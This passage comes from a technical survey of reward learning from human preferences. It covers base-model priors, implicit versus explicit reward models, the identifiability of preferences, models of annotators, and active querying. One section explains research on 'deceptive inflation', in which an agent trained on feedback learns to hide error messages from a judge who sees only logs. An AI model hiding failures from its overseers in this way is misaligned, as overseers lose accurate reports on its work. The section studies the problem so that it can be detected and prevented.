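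Two further results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma. The gap between the Qwen and Llama reward models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, seemed to widen. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from the other source.

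The second case is Yang and colleagues' generalizable reward models, which keep training the word-predicting layer. The Gemma and Llama versions still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Continuing to train the word-predicting layer is meant to protect pretrained features. Christian and colleagues suggest it may preserve the base model's values along with its knowledge, but they note that testing this needs a more targeted experiment.

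According to Christian and colleagues, Sonia Murthy and colleagues found much the same pattern in concurrent work on how language models trade off values during training on human feedback. The choice of base model had a lasting effect, with differences that were largest at the start and narrowed without disappearing.

### From single words to whole responses

It is unclear how much these results matter for the longer responses that reward models usually score. A career adviser's 200-word answer might mention both independence and family, and its score would also reflect accuracy, tone, length and organisation. A difference in how two models rank isolated words could have a large effect on that score or almost none. Christian and colleagues point out that in their 2025 study they also searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found similar patterns, but nine tokens is only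 a short sentence. They infer from the highest-scoring words, rather than from policies they trained, that the preferences would carry over to policies.

One-word answers may well exaggerate the influence of pretraining. Preference datasets consist mostly of longer responses, so a single noun is an unfamiliar input, and the prior matters most on unfamiliar inputs. The reward models also gave similar results for nouns and for ungrammatical answers such as verbs and adjectives, which suggests that their scores for single words partly reflect loose associations rather than a judgment of the word as an answer.

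We also can't determine from the experiments which base model is wrong. No one collected human rankings of these words, and people would surely disagree about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing. If a developer wants to represent one person with a definite view, at most one of two conflicting rankings can be right, and both may be wrong. A single ranking may not be right if the developer wants to represent a divided public. Training on enough comparisons to make the two models agree would not settle the matter, since they could agree on a ranking that the annotators would reject.

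The results show that the choice of base model can change what a reward model favours even when the preference data and training method stay the same. A developer who compared base models only by benchmark accuracy would miss this. All ten of the public reward models ranked among the top 40 on RewardBench.

### The form of the reward model is also a prior

Two reward models trained from the same pretrained weights, on the same comparisons and with the same loss, can still differ on new responses because they compute the score in different ways. An explicit reward model computes it from the hidden representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each token.

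Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implicit and explicit reward models on chat, instruction-following and summarisation data, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons from the training source, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On comparisons from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

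The difference between the reward models also affected the policies trained with them. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels a policy's new responses, and the policy then trains on those labels. The policy started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

One explanation was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. It could not produce a single correct route, so it had learned to check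 solutions without learning to find them.

Razin and colleagues trace the gap between DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model to the implicit reward's dependence on specific words. Suppose every preferred response in the training data is "Yes", every rejected one is "No", and the hidden representations stay fixed. DPO raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", but it changes the probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" by the same factor, because neither word appeared in training. Their implicit rewards therefore remain equal, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the pretrained network represents "Sure" similarly to "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove both results for one-word responses.

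With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. The researchers wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds were perfect on the original responses, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. If two ways of agreeing are both likely at the same point in a response, raising the probability of one lowers the other's, so training on one phrase can lower the implicit reward of its paraphrase.

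Whether explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones depends on how the new data differ from the training data. In a test with six language models trained on general chat, explicit reward models usually did better when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, but implicit reward models did as well or better on mathematics and code. This qualifies the result from Lin and colleagues, whose unfamiliar data came mostly from other chat and summarisation sources, where similar content appears in different words.

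Generalising through meaning is also harmful when the comparisons are wrong. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found that two explicit reward models from one lab, trained to prefer bad advice in a single field, extended that preference to seven other fields. The reward models did so more completely than the corresponding language models trained on the same data.

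## Assumptions about the person who gives the feedback

Learning a reward function from people requires a model of how they turn what they want into choices, such as the Bradley-Terry model. Developers choose this model before they see any comparisons, so it is also an auxiliary signal. Changing it can change the best-fitting reward function, or even reverse it.

### A rational person and a perfectly irrational one

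Suppose Maria always picks coffee over tea. She may prefer coffee and choose what she prefers, prefer tea and always choose what she likes less, or have no preference and pick coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, but an assistant trying to please her would serve coffee if the first is true and tea if the second is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this puzzle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward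 function and always produces the same behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore can't use behaviour to rule out any reward function.

One alternative explanation reverses everything. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

If the planner p always picks the option with the highest reward, −p always picks the one with the lowest. A person with planner −p and reward −R therefore behaves exactly like a person with planner p and reward R. This is true in every environment, so observing Maria in new situations can't distinguish the two, although it can remove some of the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe.

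Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong choice gives a loss of 2. Flipping a coin gives an average loss of 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

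### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit the behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. Such a program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour.

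A few extra lines of code turn a description of a person's behaviour into a complete pair of planner and reward function. The reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is close to the shortest possible, and it implies that the person never makes a mistake. A pair that matches our own judgment that someone has goals and particular weaknesses also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a longer program, so a preference for simplicity favours the first pair.

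Simplicity doesn't rule out the reversed pair either, since a short program can put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a reversal that takes 10 bits could make the reversed pair about 1,000 times less likely than the original. But it could also do the opposite, because the same 10 bits turn the reversed pair back into the original, and which of the two has the shorter program can depend on the programming language.

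Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal because they hold for "reasonable" languages, a term that has no settled definition. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a one-character program, but they would already have to know the pair.

### Replies and minimal assumptions

Physicists could use either general relativity or a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, because the two make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, argues that the choice of explanation does matter for preferences, because an AI might act on them. A commenter on the post suggests that an AI might infer that someone who drinks coffee doesn't really want it and drinks it because of some limitation. In the commenter's other example, the AI infers that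 people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, since they would behave as if they wanted it after trying it. With a suitable model of human error, either conclusion fits the behaviour.

Another assumption, which most methods make, is that people are roughly rational. Suppose someone picks option 1 with probability sigmoid(α · gap), where the gap is option 1's reward minus the other option's. The reversed pair has a negative α, so the Bradley-Terry model rules it out by setting α to 1. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If Maria would be better off by 1 point going to bed early but stays up late on 70% of nights, the fitted model gives going to bed early a reward 0.85 points lower than staying up, since log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

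Researchers can also infer biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 2015 in which Evans and colleagues did this for biases such as short-sighted planning. This works because the researchers chose a short list of possible planners. If the person's actual bias is missing from the list, the algorithm may mistake its effects for preferences. A more ambitious idea is to treat biases as efficient uses of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

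People can recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that nobody could deduce from behaviour alone.

Even a small normative assumption can rule out many explanations of a person's behavior. If we assume that people dislike burns, then someone who avoids hot stoves can't be choosing the worst option there. If the same planner also governs the person's other choices, this rules out the reversed pair everywhere. It doesn't settle whether Maria likes coffee or drinks it out of habit, because both explanations are consistent with disliking burns. To settle that, we might assume that a choice is a mistake if the person would undo it after calm reflection. But if Maria's doctor is listening, and that is the only reason she says she would give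 up coffee, an assistant that relied on this assumption would take away something she wants.

### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

Even if people choose sensibly, they might be comparing different things. Researchers usually assume that someone comparing two clips of behaviour looks at partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions available. When actions have predictable results,

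regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best policy would earn from that point on. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then the sigmoid of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time.

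Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The models therefore predict the same choices between complete responses to the same prompt, if nothing follows the response. They can differ when people judge an excerpt or one turn of a longer conversation.

If people do choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length determine which policies are optimal. Regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the clip is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show all the optimal actions. The theorem uses only the order of the clips, so it doesn't depend on annotators making mistakes, and it holds even if the discount is unknown. It doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of imperfect policies.

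Partial return gives no such guarantee. As the earlier coin-flip example showed, error-free choices between outcomes reveal only their order. Suppose a gamble pays w or loses 10, with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe 0. Someone who judges by partial return makes the same choices whether w is 9 or 11. Someone who judges by regret prefers the safe option if w is 9 and the gamble if w is 11, even in a clip where the gamble loses, because it was the better decision.

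### What people did in the delivery game

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost a small amount that depended on the road. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 workers.

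On held-out preferences, random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice the person made, so the regret model was better but still left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, as the regret model predicts.

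Knox and colleagues also learned reward functions from these preferences. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, although the regret model's policy usually earned slightly more. The comparison favored the partial return model, because some of the pairs had been collected specifically to help it. Without those pairs, the partial return model did worse than a policy that moved at random.

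Regret is harder to use because it depends on the best policy for each candidate reward function, which changes during training. Knox and colleagues approximate that policy with the best of a fixed set. The model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which a beginner watching chess may not be able to do.

The consequences of assuming the wrong model depend on which model people actually follow. If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it learns that a step towards the van's destination is worth 2 more than a step away, although the true reward for either is −1. The feedback still doesn't determine the constant added to every step's reward, so the learned rewards could be 0 and −2, which would send the van to its destination. They could also be 1.5 and −0.5, in which case the van would earn 1 point each time it drove forward and back, and would never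 arrive. If the destination moved, the learned reward would still favour steps towards the old one.

Suppose people judge clips by their outcomes, but the algorithm assumes they judge by regret. They always prefer a winning gamble to the safe option, and the safe option to a losing gamble. The regret model has to give winning and losing gambles the same score because both show the same decision. If the two comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting model scores gambling and playing safe equally, even if the prize is 1,000.

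### Judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can also be wrong about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while the judge sees only a log. The agent can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

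Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 (because it is harder to repair) and skipping the installation 0. Suppose also that a judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped the installation. The judge then values an empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
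|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

A standard algorithm assumes that the judge sees everything, so it learns the values in the last column and trains the agent to hide errors. Hiding errors looks better than normal logging unless the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%, which makes an empty log look worse than a visible error.

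Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better because it makes the judge overestimate it. The opposite fault is overjustification, where a policy sacrifices actual performance to correct the judge's underestimate of it. For example, if successful installations leave no message and the judge suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to produce long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that when the judge's observations are a fixed function of events, a policy that looks best but is not the best must show at least one of these faults.

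### What remains open when the beliefs are known

The algorithm could instead use a model of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but compares the returns the judge expects given what is visible. If the algorithm knows these beliefs exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every run up to two kinds of change. One is a constant added to every run's return. The other is any change that a reward function could produce and that averages to zero, under the judge's beliefs, for every possible observation.

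In the installation example, let h be the value of a hidden failure and k the value of skipping the installation. The judge's choices reveal only that an empty log is worth

0.2h + 0.8k = −1.

The true values, −5 and 0, satisfy this equation, but so do 15 and −5. An agent trained on the second pair would value a hidden failure more than a success. Lang and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in their version, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors. An agent can therefore still learn to hide errors when the model of the judge is correct.

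The ambiguity disappears if some logs show explicitly that the agent skipped the installation. The comparisons then show that k is 0, and the equation gives h = −5. This value depends on the assumed 20%. If the algorithm instead assumes that the judge suspects a hidden failure 40% of the time, it infers h = −1/0.4 = −2.5. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = 1.75 on average, more than normal logging, so the agent hides them again. The same happens for any assumed probability above 25%. Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided that no ambiguity remains.

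Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four versions of their installation examples, using simulated judges with known beliefs. The standard method chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the method that modelled the judge's beliefs chose the best policy in three. It failed in the other because some ambiguity remained. The theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute that success to luck.

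More comparisons can't make up for a wrong model of what is hidden. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, show this for a related problem, in which the learning algorithm itself has to infer hidden states. Their bound on the reward error has one term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how accurately the algorithm models the environment.

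### Belief models that only have to cover the true one

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people think in terms of features, because nobody can write down the probability that a judge gives to every possible course of events. A piece of code, for example, might contain a vulnerability or a syntax error, and it might be simple or valid. The true value of the code is the sum of its features, weighted by how much the judge cares about each. The judge's rating uses the same weights, but only for the features that the judge believes are present.

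In one of their examples, a judge rates four pieces of code. One contains a vulnerability, but the judge doesn't see a vulnerability in any of them. The ratings therefore can't show how much the judge cares about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly.

Lang and Forré show that one more piece of code, whose vulnerability the judge notices, resolves the ambiguity. Suppose valid code is worth 4 and a vulnerability is worth −10. The judge rates the code with the missed vulnerability at 4 and the code with the noticed one at −6. Given which vulnerability the judge missed, an algorithm can infer the −10 from the difference between the ratings and correct the 4 to −6.

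If the algorithm wrongly assumes that the judge noticed both, it has two ratings for what look like the same features. The least-squares fit is their average, −1, which gives an estimated penalty of only 5 for a vulnerability. If the judge misses nine vulnerabilities out of ten, the average rises to 3 and the estimated penalty falls to 1.

A developer is unlikely to know a judge's exact features either. Lang and Forré therefore require only a substitute model that covers the true one. For every set of weights the judge might have, the substitute must have weights that give the same true values and the same ratings. For example, a judge may treat security flaws as a single feature, while the substitute lists several kinds separately and can still represent the judge by giving each kind the same weight. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the substitute model, any weights that reproduce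 the ratings also give the right true values.

A richer substitute can be more ambiguous than the true model, though. In another example, a robot hand presses a button on a small grid, and the judge, who views the grid from below, can't tell its two rows apart. The judge's ratings can't rule out a reward function that adds 1 for pressing in one position and subtracts 1 for pressing in its mirror image, because the two changes cancel in every view. The ambiguity disappears if the model requires mirror images to have equal rewards. That requirement is correct for a judge who doesn't care about orientation, but it would exclude the true reward function for a judge who does.

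Lang and Forré propose building such a model from a large pretrained model, whose internal representations would serve as the features. They base this on evidence that simple linear combinations of these representations often correspond to human concepts. To represent what the judge believes, developers could prompt or fine-tune the same model to simulate how a typical evaluator thinks. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. If the model still detected a vulnerability that the judge would miss, the algorithm would again underestimate how much the judge cares about vulnerabilities.

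### Experts whose labels may be reversed

Several annotators can differ in reliability, and some may consistently prefer the worse option. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn one shared reward function R and a trust value α for each expert. Expert k prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

sigmoid(α_k · (R(run 1) − R(run 2))).

A reliable expert has positive trust and someone who answers at random has zero trust. If an expert's trust is negative, the method reverses that expert's labels and learns from them.

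The ambiguity in Maria's choice between coffee and tea also arises here. Suppose run 1 is better by 2 points, three experts have a trust value of 1, and a fourth has a trust value of −1. Each of the first three experts prefers run 1 with 88% probability, and the fourth does so with 12% probability. These probabilities would be the same if run 1 were worse by 2 points and every trust value had the opposite sign. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this reversal is the only ambiguity besides the usual additive constant, provided that the comparisons link all the runs, the experts' comparisons overlap, and the largest absolute trust value is fixed at 1.

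Training must still end with one of the two signs. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for every run and equal trust in every expert, so the first update follows the majority. Once the reward begins to agree with the majority, trust in those experts rises and trust in the others falls, which moves the reward further in the same direction. As with the two weights in the length and correctness example, the starting point determines which of the equally well-fitting solutions training reaches.

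They tested this on simulated experts, with 200 random seeds for each group. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right sign.

| Experts | Start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, starting at zero gave the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, compared with about 57% for the large random start. When the two groups were equal in size, the result was close to chance. Small random starting rewards also worked well. The experts in these simulations labelled separate sets of pairs, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't strictly apply, but all their labels trained the same reward function, which linked the experts in practice.

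The method amplifies whatever the majority prefers. In the example with a gap of 2, pooling the labels of three reliable experts and one reversed expert would shrink the estimated gap to 0.8, and learning the trust values restores it to 2. But if three experts are reversed and one is reliable, pooling gives −0.8 and the trust method gives −2. The trust method reverses the reliable expert's labels, so it gives the wrong answer with more confidence than pooling does.

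A majority of experts can be mistaken without being malicious. Three annotators who are swayed by a confident tone could outvote one who checks the facts, and the method would treat the careful annotator's labels as reversed. The method also assumes that everyone's choices reflect the same reward function. If three people want short answers and one wants detailed ones, it may mistake the fourth person's preference for a systematic error and count it as further support for short answers.

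## Questions and environments chosen to separate the remaining candidates

Most of the signals described so far apply to existing data. Active reward learning instead selects new questions, or new settings in which to observe a person, for which the remaining reward functions predict different responses. In the length and correctness example, 100 pairs that separated the two features were enough to determine their weights. Active reward learning searches for such pairs automatically.

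### Choosing the next comparison

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, usually as a set of sampled candidates. It selects the available comparison whose answer should reveal the most about which candidate is right. It then asks a person to make that comparison, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

Suppose only two candidates remain, each with a probability of 50%. One gives 2.197 points for correctness and nothing for length, and the other does the reverse. The algorithm could ask about a long correct answer and a short wrong one. Both candidates predict that people pick the long correct answer 90% of the time, so the probabilities stay at 50% whatever the annotator says. It could instead ask about a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The correctness candidate gives the short answer a 90% chance of winning, and the length candidate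 gives it 10%. If the annotator picks the short answer, the probability of the correctness candidate becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If a second annotator gives the same answer, it rises to 0.988. The opposite answer would return it to 0.5.

To rank questions before asking them, the algorithm computes how much information each one should provide:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | candidate).

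H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals 1 for an even chance and 0.47 for a 90% chance. The question that both candidates answer alike scores 0.47 − 0.47 = 0, and the one that separates them scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. We subtract because an unpredictable answer can still be uninformative. If two answers are equally long and equally correct, both candidates predict an even split, and the annotator's choice reveals nothing about the reward.

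Developers who collect all their comparisons in one batch can't adapt each question to the last answer, but their choice of pairs still matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result by Pukdee and colleagues, who found that the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin between the responses in each pair and on how well the pairs connect the responses. A larger margin leaves more room for error before the estimated order of two responses flips, and better connections make the estimates more precise.

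### Features that the demonstrations left open

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not mind how close the cup comes to the laptop, or may have been too busy to control the distance.

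Their model gives each demonstrated run a probability proportional to

exp(sum over features of β_i · w_i · φ_i),

where φ_i is the run's total for a feature such as distance from the laptop, w_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how closely they attended to it. Only the product of β_i and w_i affects the demonstrations. A person who cares but paid no attention therefore produces the same runs as one who paid attention but doesn't care.

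People who control a feature keep it within a narrow range, so the method measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. For comparison, the researchers simulate policies that optimise the feature and policies that ignore it, and record the variance under each. Suppose the observed variance is six times as likely under policies that ignore the feature as under policies that optimise it. If the person was equally likely beforehand to control the feature or ignore it, the probability that they ignored it is now 6/7, or about 86%.

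The method compares every possible set of uncontrolled features in this way and picks the most probable one. Because the number of sets doubles with each feature, a language model first removes features that look irrelevant to the task. Removing four of eight features cuts the number of sets from 256 to 16.

When a feature varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may not have been paying attention to it, so the robot has to ask. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot requests more demonstrations that attend to the uncontrolled features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), by the same three researchers, objects that this puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate those features, and asks for comparisons between pairs of runs instead.

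An ordinary active learner would start from the reward distribution inferred from the demonstrations. That distribution can be badly wrong, because the usual model assumes equal attention to everything and treats wide variation in a feature as a sign that the feature doesn't matter. Suppose the distribution gives 95% probability to the candidate that ignores distance from the laptop, and 5% to a candidate that predicts people will choose the more distant of two runs 90% of the time. Each choice of the more distant run multiplies the odds of the second candidate by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so five such choices would only bring the odds to about even. The learner would also undervalue the question, estimating its expected information gain at 0.025 bits, compared with 0.147 bits at even odds.

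Merker and colleagues therefore edit the distribution before asking any questions. They keep the estimated weights for features the demonstrations covered well, replace the estimates for uncontrolled features with a flat distribution, and concentrate the weights near zero for features the language model judged irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the uncontrolled features, so the information criterion, which they take from 2019 work by Bıyık and colleagues, favours pairs of runs that differ in those features. They can also add a message asking the person to focus on one uncontrolled feature, and the algorithm then assumes that no other feature affects the answer.

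### Results with simulated and human teachers

In the simulations, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distractors. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations and neglected one or two of the features that mattered. Each method's score was the true reward of the 20 test runs that its learned reward ranked highest.

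Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior outperformed ordinary active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene. Concentrating only the irrelevant weights near zero helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates. Sometimes the diagnosis wrongly flagged a feature the teacher had controlled well. The edit then discarded useful information, and performance was worse until the comparisons replaced it.

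The messages had mixed effects in simulation. When the teacher had neglected one feature, performance rose quickly and then declined as the questions continued. The answers measured the weight on that feature but not its balance against the others.

Twelve people then answered ten questions about the coffee scene for each of two tasks, with and without the edited prior and with and without the message. The prior and the message each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both worked best. The message also made the questions easier to answer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants showed no clear preference for it, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

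This study tested the questions but not the diagnosis. A simulated teacher supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected features. They also told participants the task's four goals. The results therefore don't show how well the whole method works with someone who neglects a feature without noticing.

The supply of possible questions also mattered in a trial with a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the teacher had neglected the distance to a cat, ordinary active learning brought the knife closer to the cat than the edited prior did. When the teacher had neglected the blade's direction, even random questions worked about as well as the edited prior. Many of the available runs differed in blade direction, but few stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so fewer pairs could show how to balance those two distances.

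### Watching people act in different environments

Potential shaping moves reward between steps without changing behaviour, but the changes cancel out only for a particular discount and set of transition probabilities. Demonstrations in a second environment where either of these differs can therefore reveal the shaping.

In the earlier example, one reward function gave a two-step run rewards of (0, 10) and another gave it (4.5, 5). Both returns were 9 at a discount of 0.9. Suppose the demonstrator could also take 6 points immediately and stop. The run is better by 3 points under both reward functions, so the demonstrations would be the same. At a discount of 0.5, the run is worth 5 under the first reward function and 7 under the second, so a demonstrator with the first would usually take the 6 points and one with the second would usually choose the run.

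Changing the transition probabilities can have the same effect. In the earlier example, lowering the risky action's chance of success left it optimal under only one of the two reward functions, so a demonstrator's choice in that environment would show which is right.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state when two environments are enough. They assume a demonstrator who balances reward against randomness, with a known parameter λ that sets the amount of randomness. If V(s) is the long-run value of state s, the reward is

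r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · (average V of the next state).

Demonstrations in one environment determine the policy π but not V, so one number per state remains free. If the same reward function r(s, a) produces policies in two environments, each policy gives an equation of this form, and the two must agree. This determines the reward up to a constant if the environments satisfy a condition that Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. Suppose two functions w1 and w2 satisfy

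w1(s) − γ1 · (average w1 of the next state) = w2(s) − γ2 · (average w2 of the next state)

for every state and action, where each side uses the discount and transition probabilities of its own environment. The condition requires at least one of the two functions to be constant. In other words, no real shaping in one environment can look like shaping in the other.

The condition fails if actions don't affect the next state. In that case, adding 5 points to the reward for every action in a state never changes a choice, whatever the discount. The free constant for each prompt is an example, because a single response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

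Environments that satisfy the condition can still be too similar to be useful. At a discount of 0.89, the two runs above would have returns of 8.90 and 8.95, and telling them apart would take a very large number of demonstrations. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that errors in the estimated policies matter more when the equations are poorly conditioned. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it depends on the outcome, new transition probabilities also change the average reward, so the two environments no longer share r(s, a).

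### Designing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrators who never make mistakes. Each choice then reveals only which option is better, and no number of environments can determine the reward's scale or level. But if the learner can design any environment and the reward depends only on the state, a small number of environments determines everything else about the reward.

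Their algorithm begins with a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. If the demonstrator accepts a 50% chance of the best state but refuses a 25% chance, the state in question is worth between 0.25 and 0.5. With 64 states, 12 rounds find the best and worst, and seven rounds of gambles determine the other values to within 0.01.

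Few real learners have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can only add walls to a maze. For each possible maze, the learner finds the result that would rule out the fewest reward functions, then picks the maze where that number is highest. This is much like choosing the next comparison.

They tested this rule in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many methods misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.97 when the mazes were random and 0.27 when the learner chose them. These figures assume that the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in every square.

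*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the use of several tasks, aiming to perform well on new ones. It also notes that the reward can remain ambiguous in a single environment, even when a person actively helps the learner.

### A few expert labels and many proxy labels

Sometimes the better source of feedback is too expensive to use widely. A hospital might have thousands of answers from trainees but only a few hundred from senior doctors. Simply pooling the two would teach the model the trainees' mistakes. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) ask when such plentiful proxy data can reduce the amount of expert data needed.

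Let π_E(x) and π_P(x) be the distributions of responses that the expert and the proxy would give to prompt x. The main condition that Zhu and colleagues give is that, for some constant L and every pair of prompts,

distance between π_E(x1) and π_E(x2) ≤ L · distance between π_P(x1) and π_P(x2).

If the proxy gives the same answer to two prompts, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert must also give the same answer to both. The expert's answer is therefore a function of the proxy's answer, and the expert data are needed only to learn this function. Zhu and colleagues also require that the proxy gives each of the expert's answers to some prompt, even if the expert gives that answer to a different prompt. Finally, a few numbers must be enough to describe each of the proxy's answers, and similar answers must have similar numbers.

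Suppose the trainees recognise two illnesses perfectly but always swap their treatments. They group the prompts correctly and know both treatments, so a few labels from a senior doctor can correct the answers to every prompt in each group. But if the trainees give the same advice for a migraine and a stroke, the condition fails for every value of L, and the model would have to learn that distinction from the expert labels alone.

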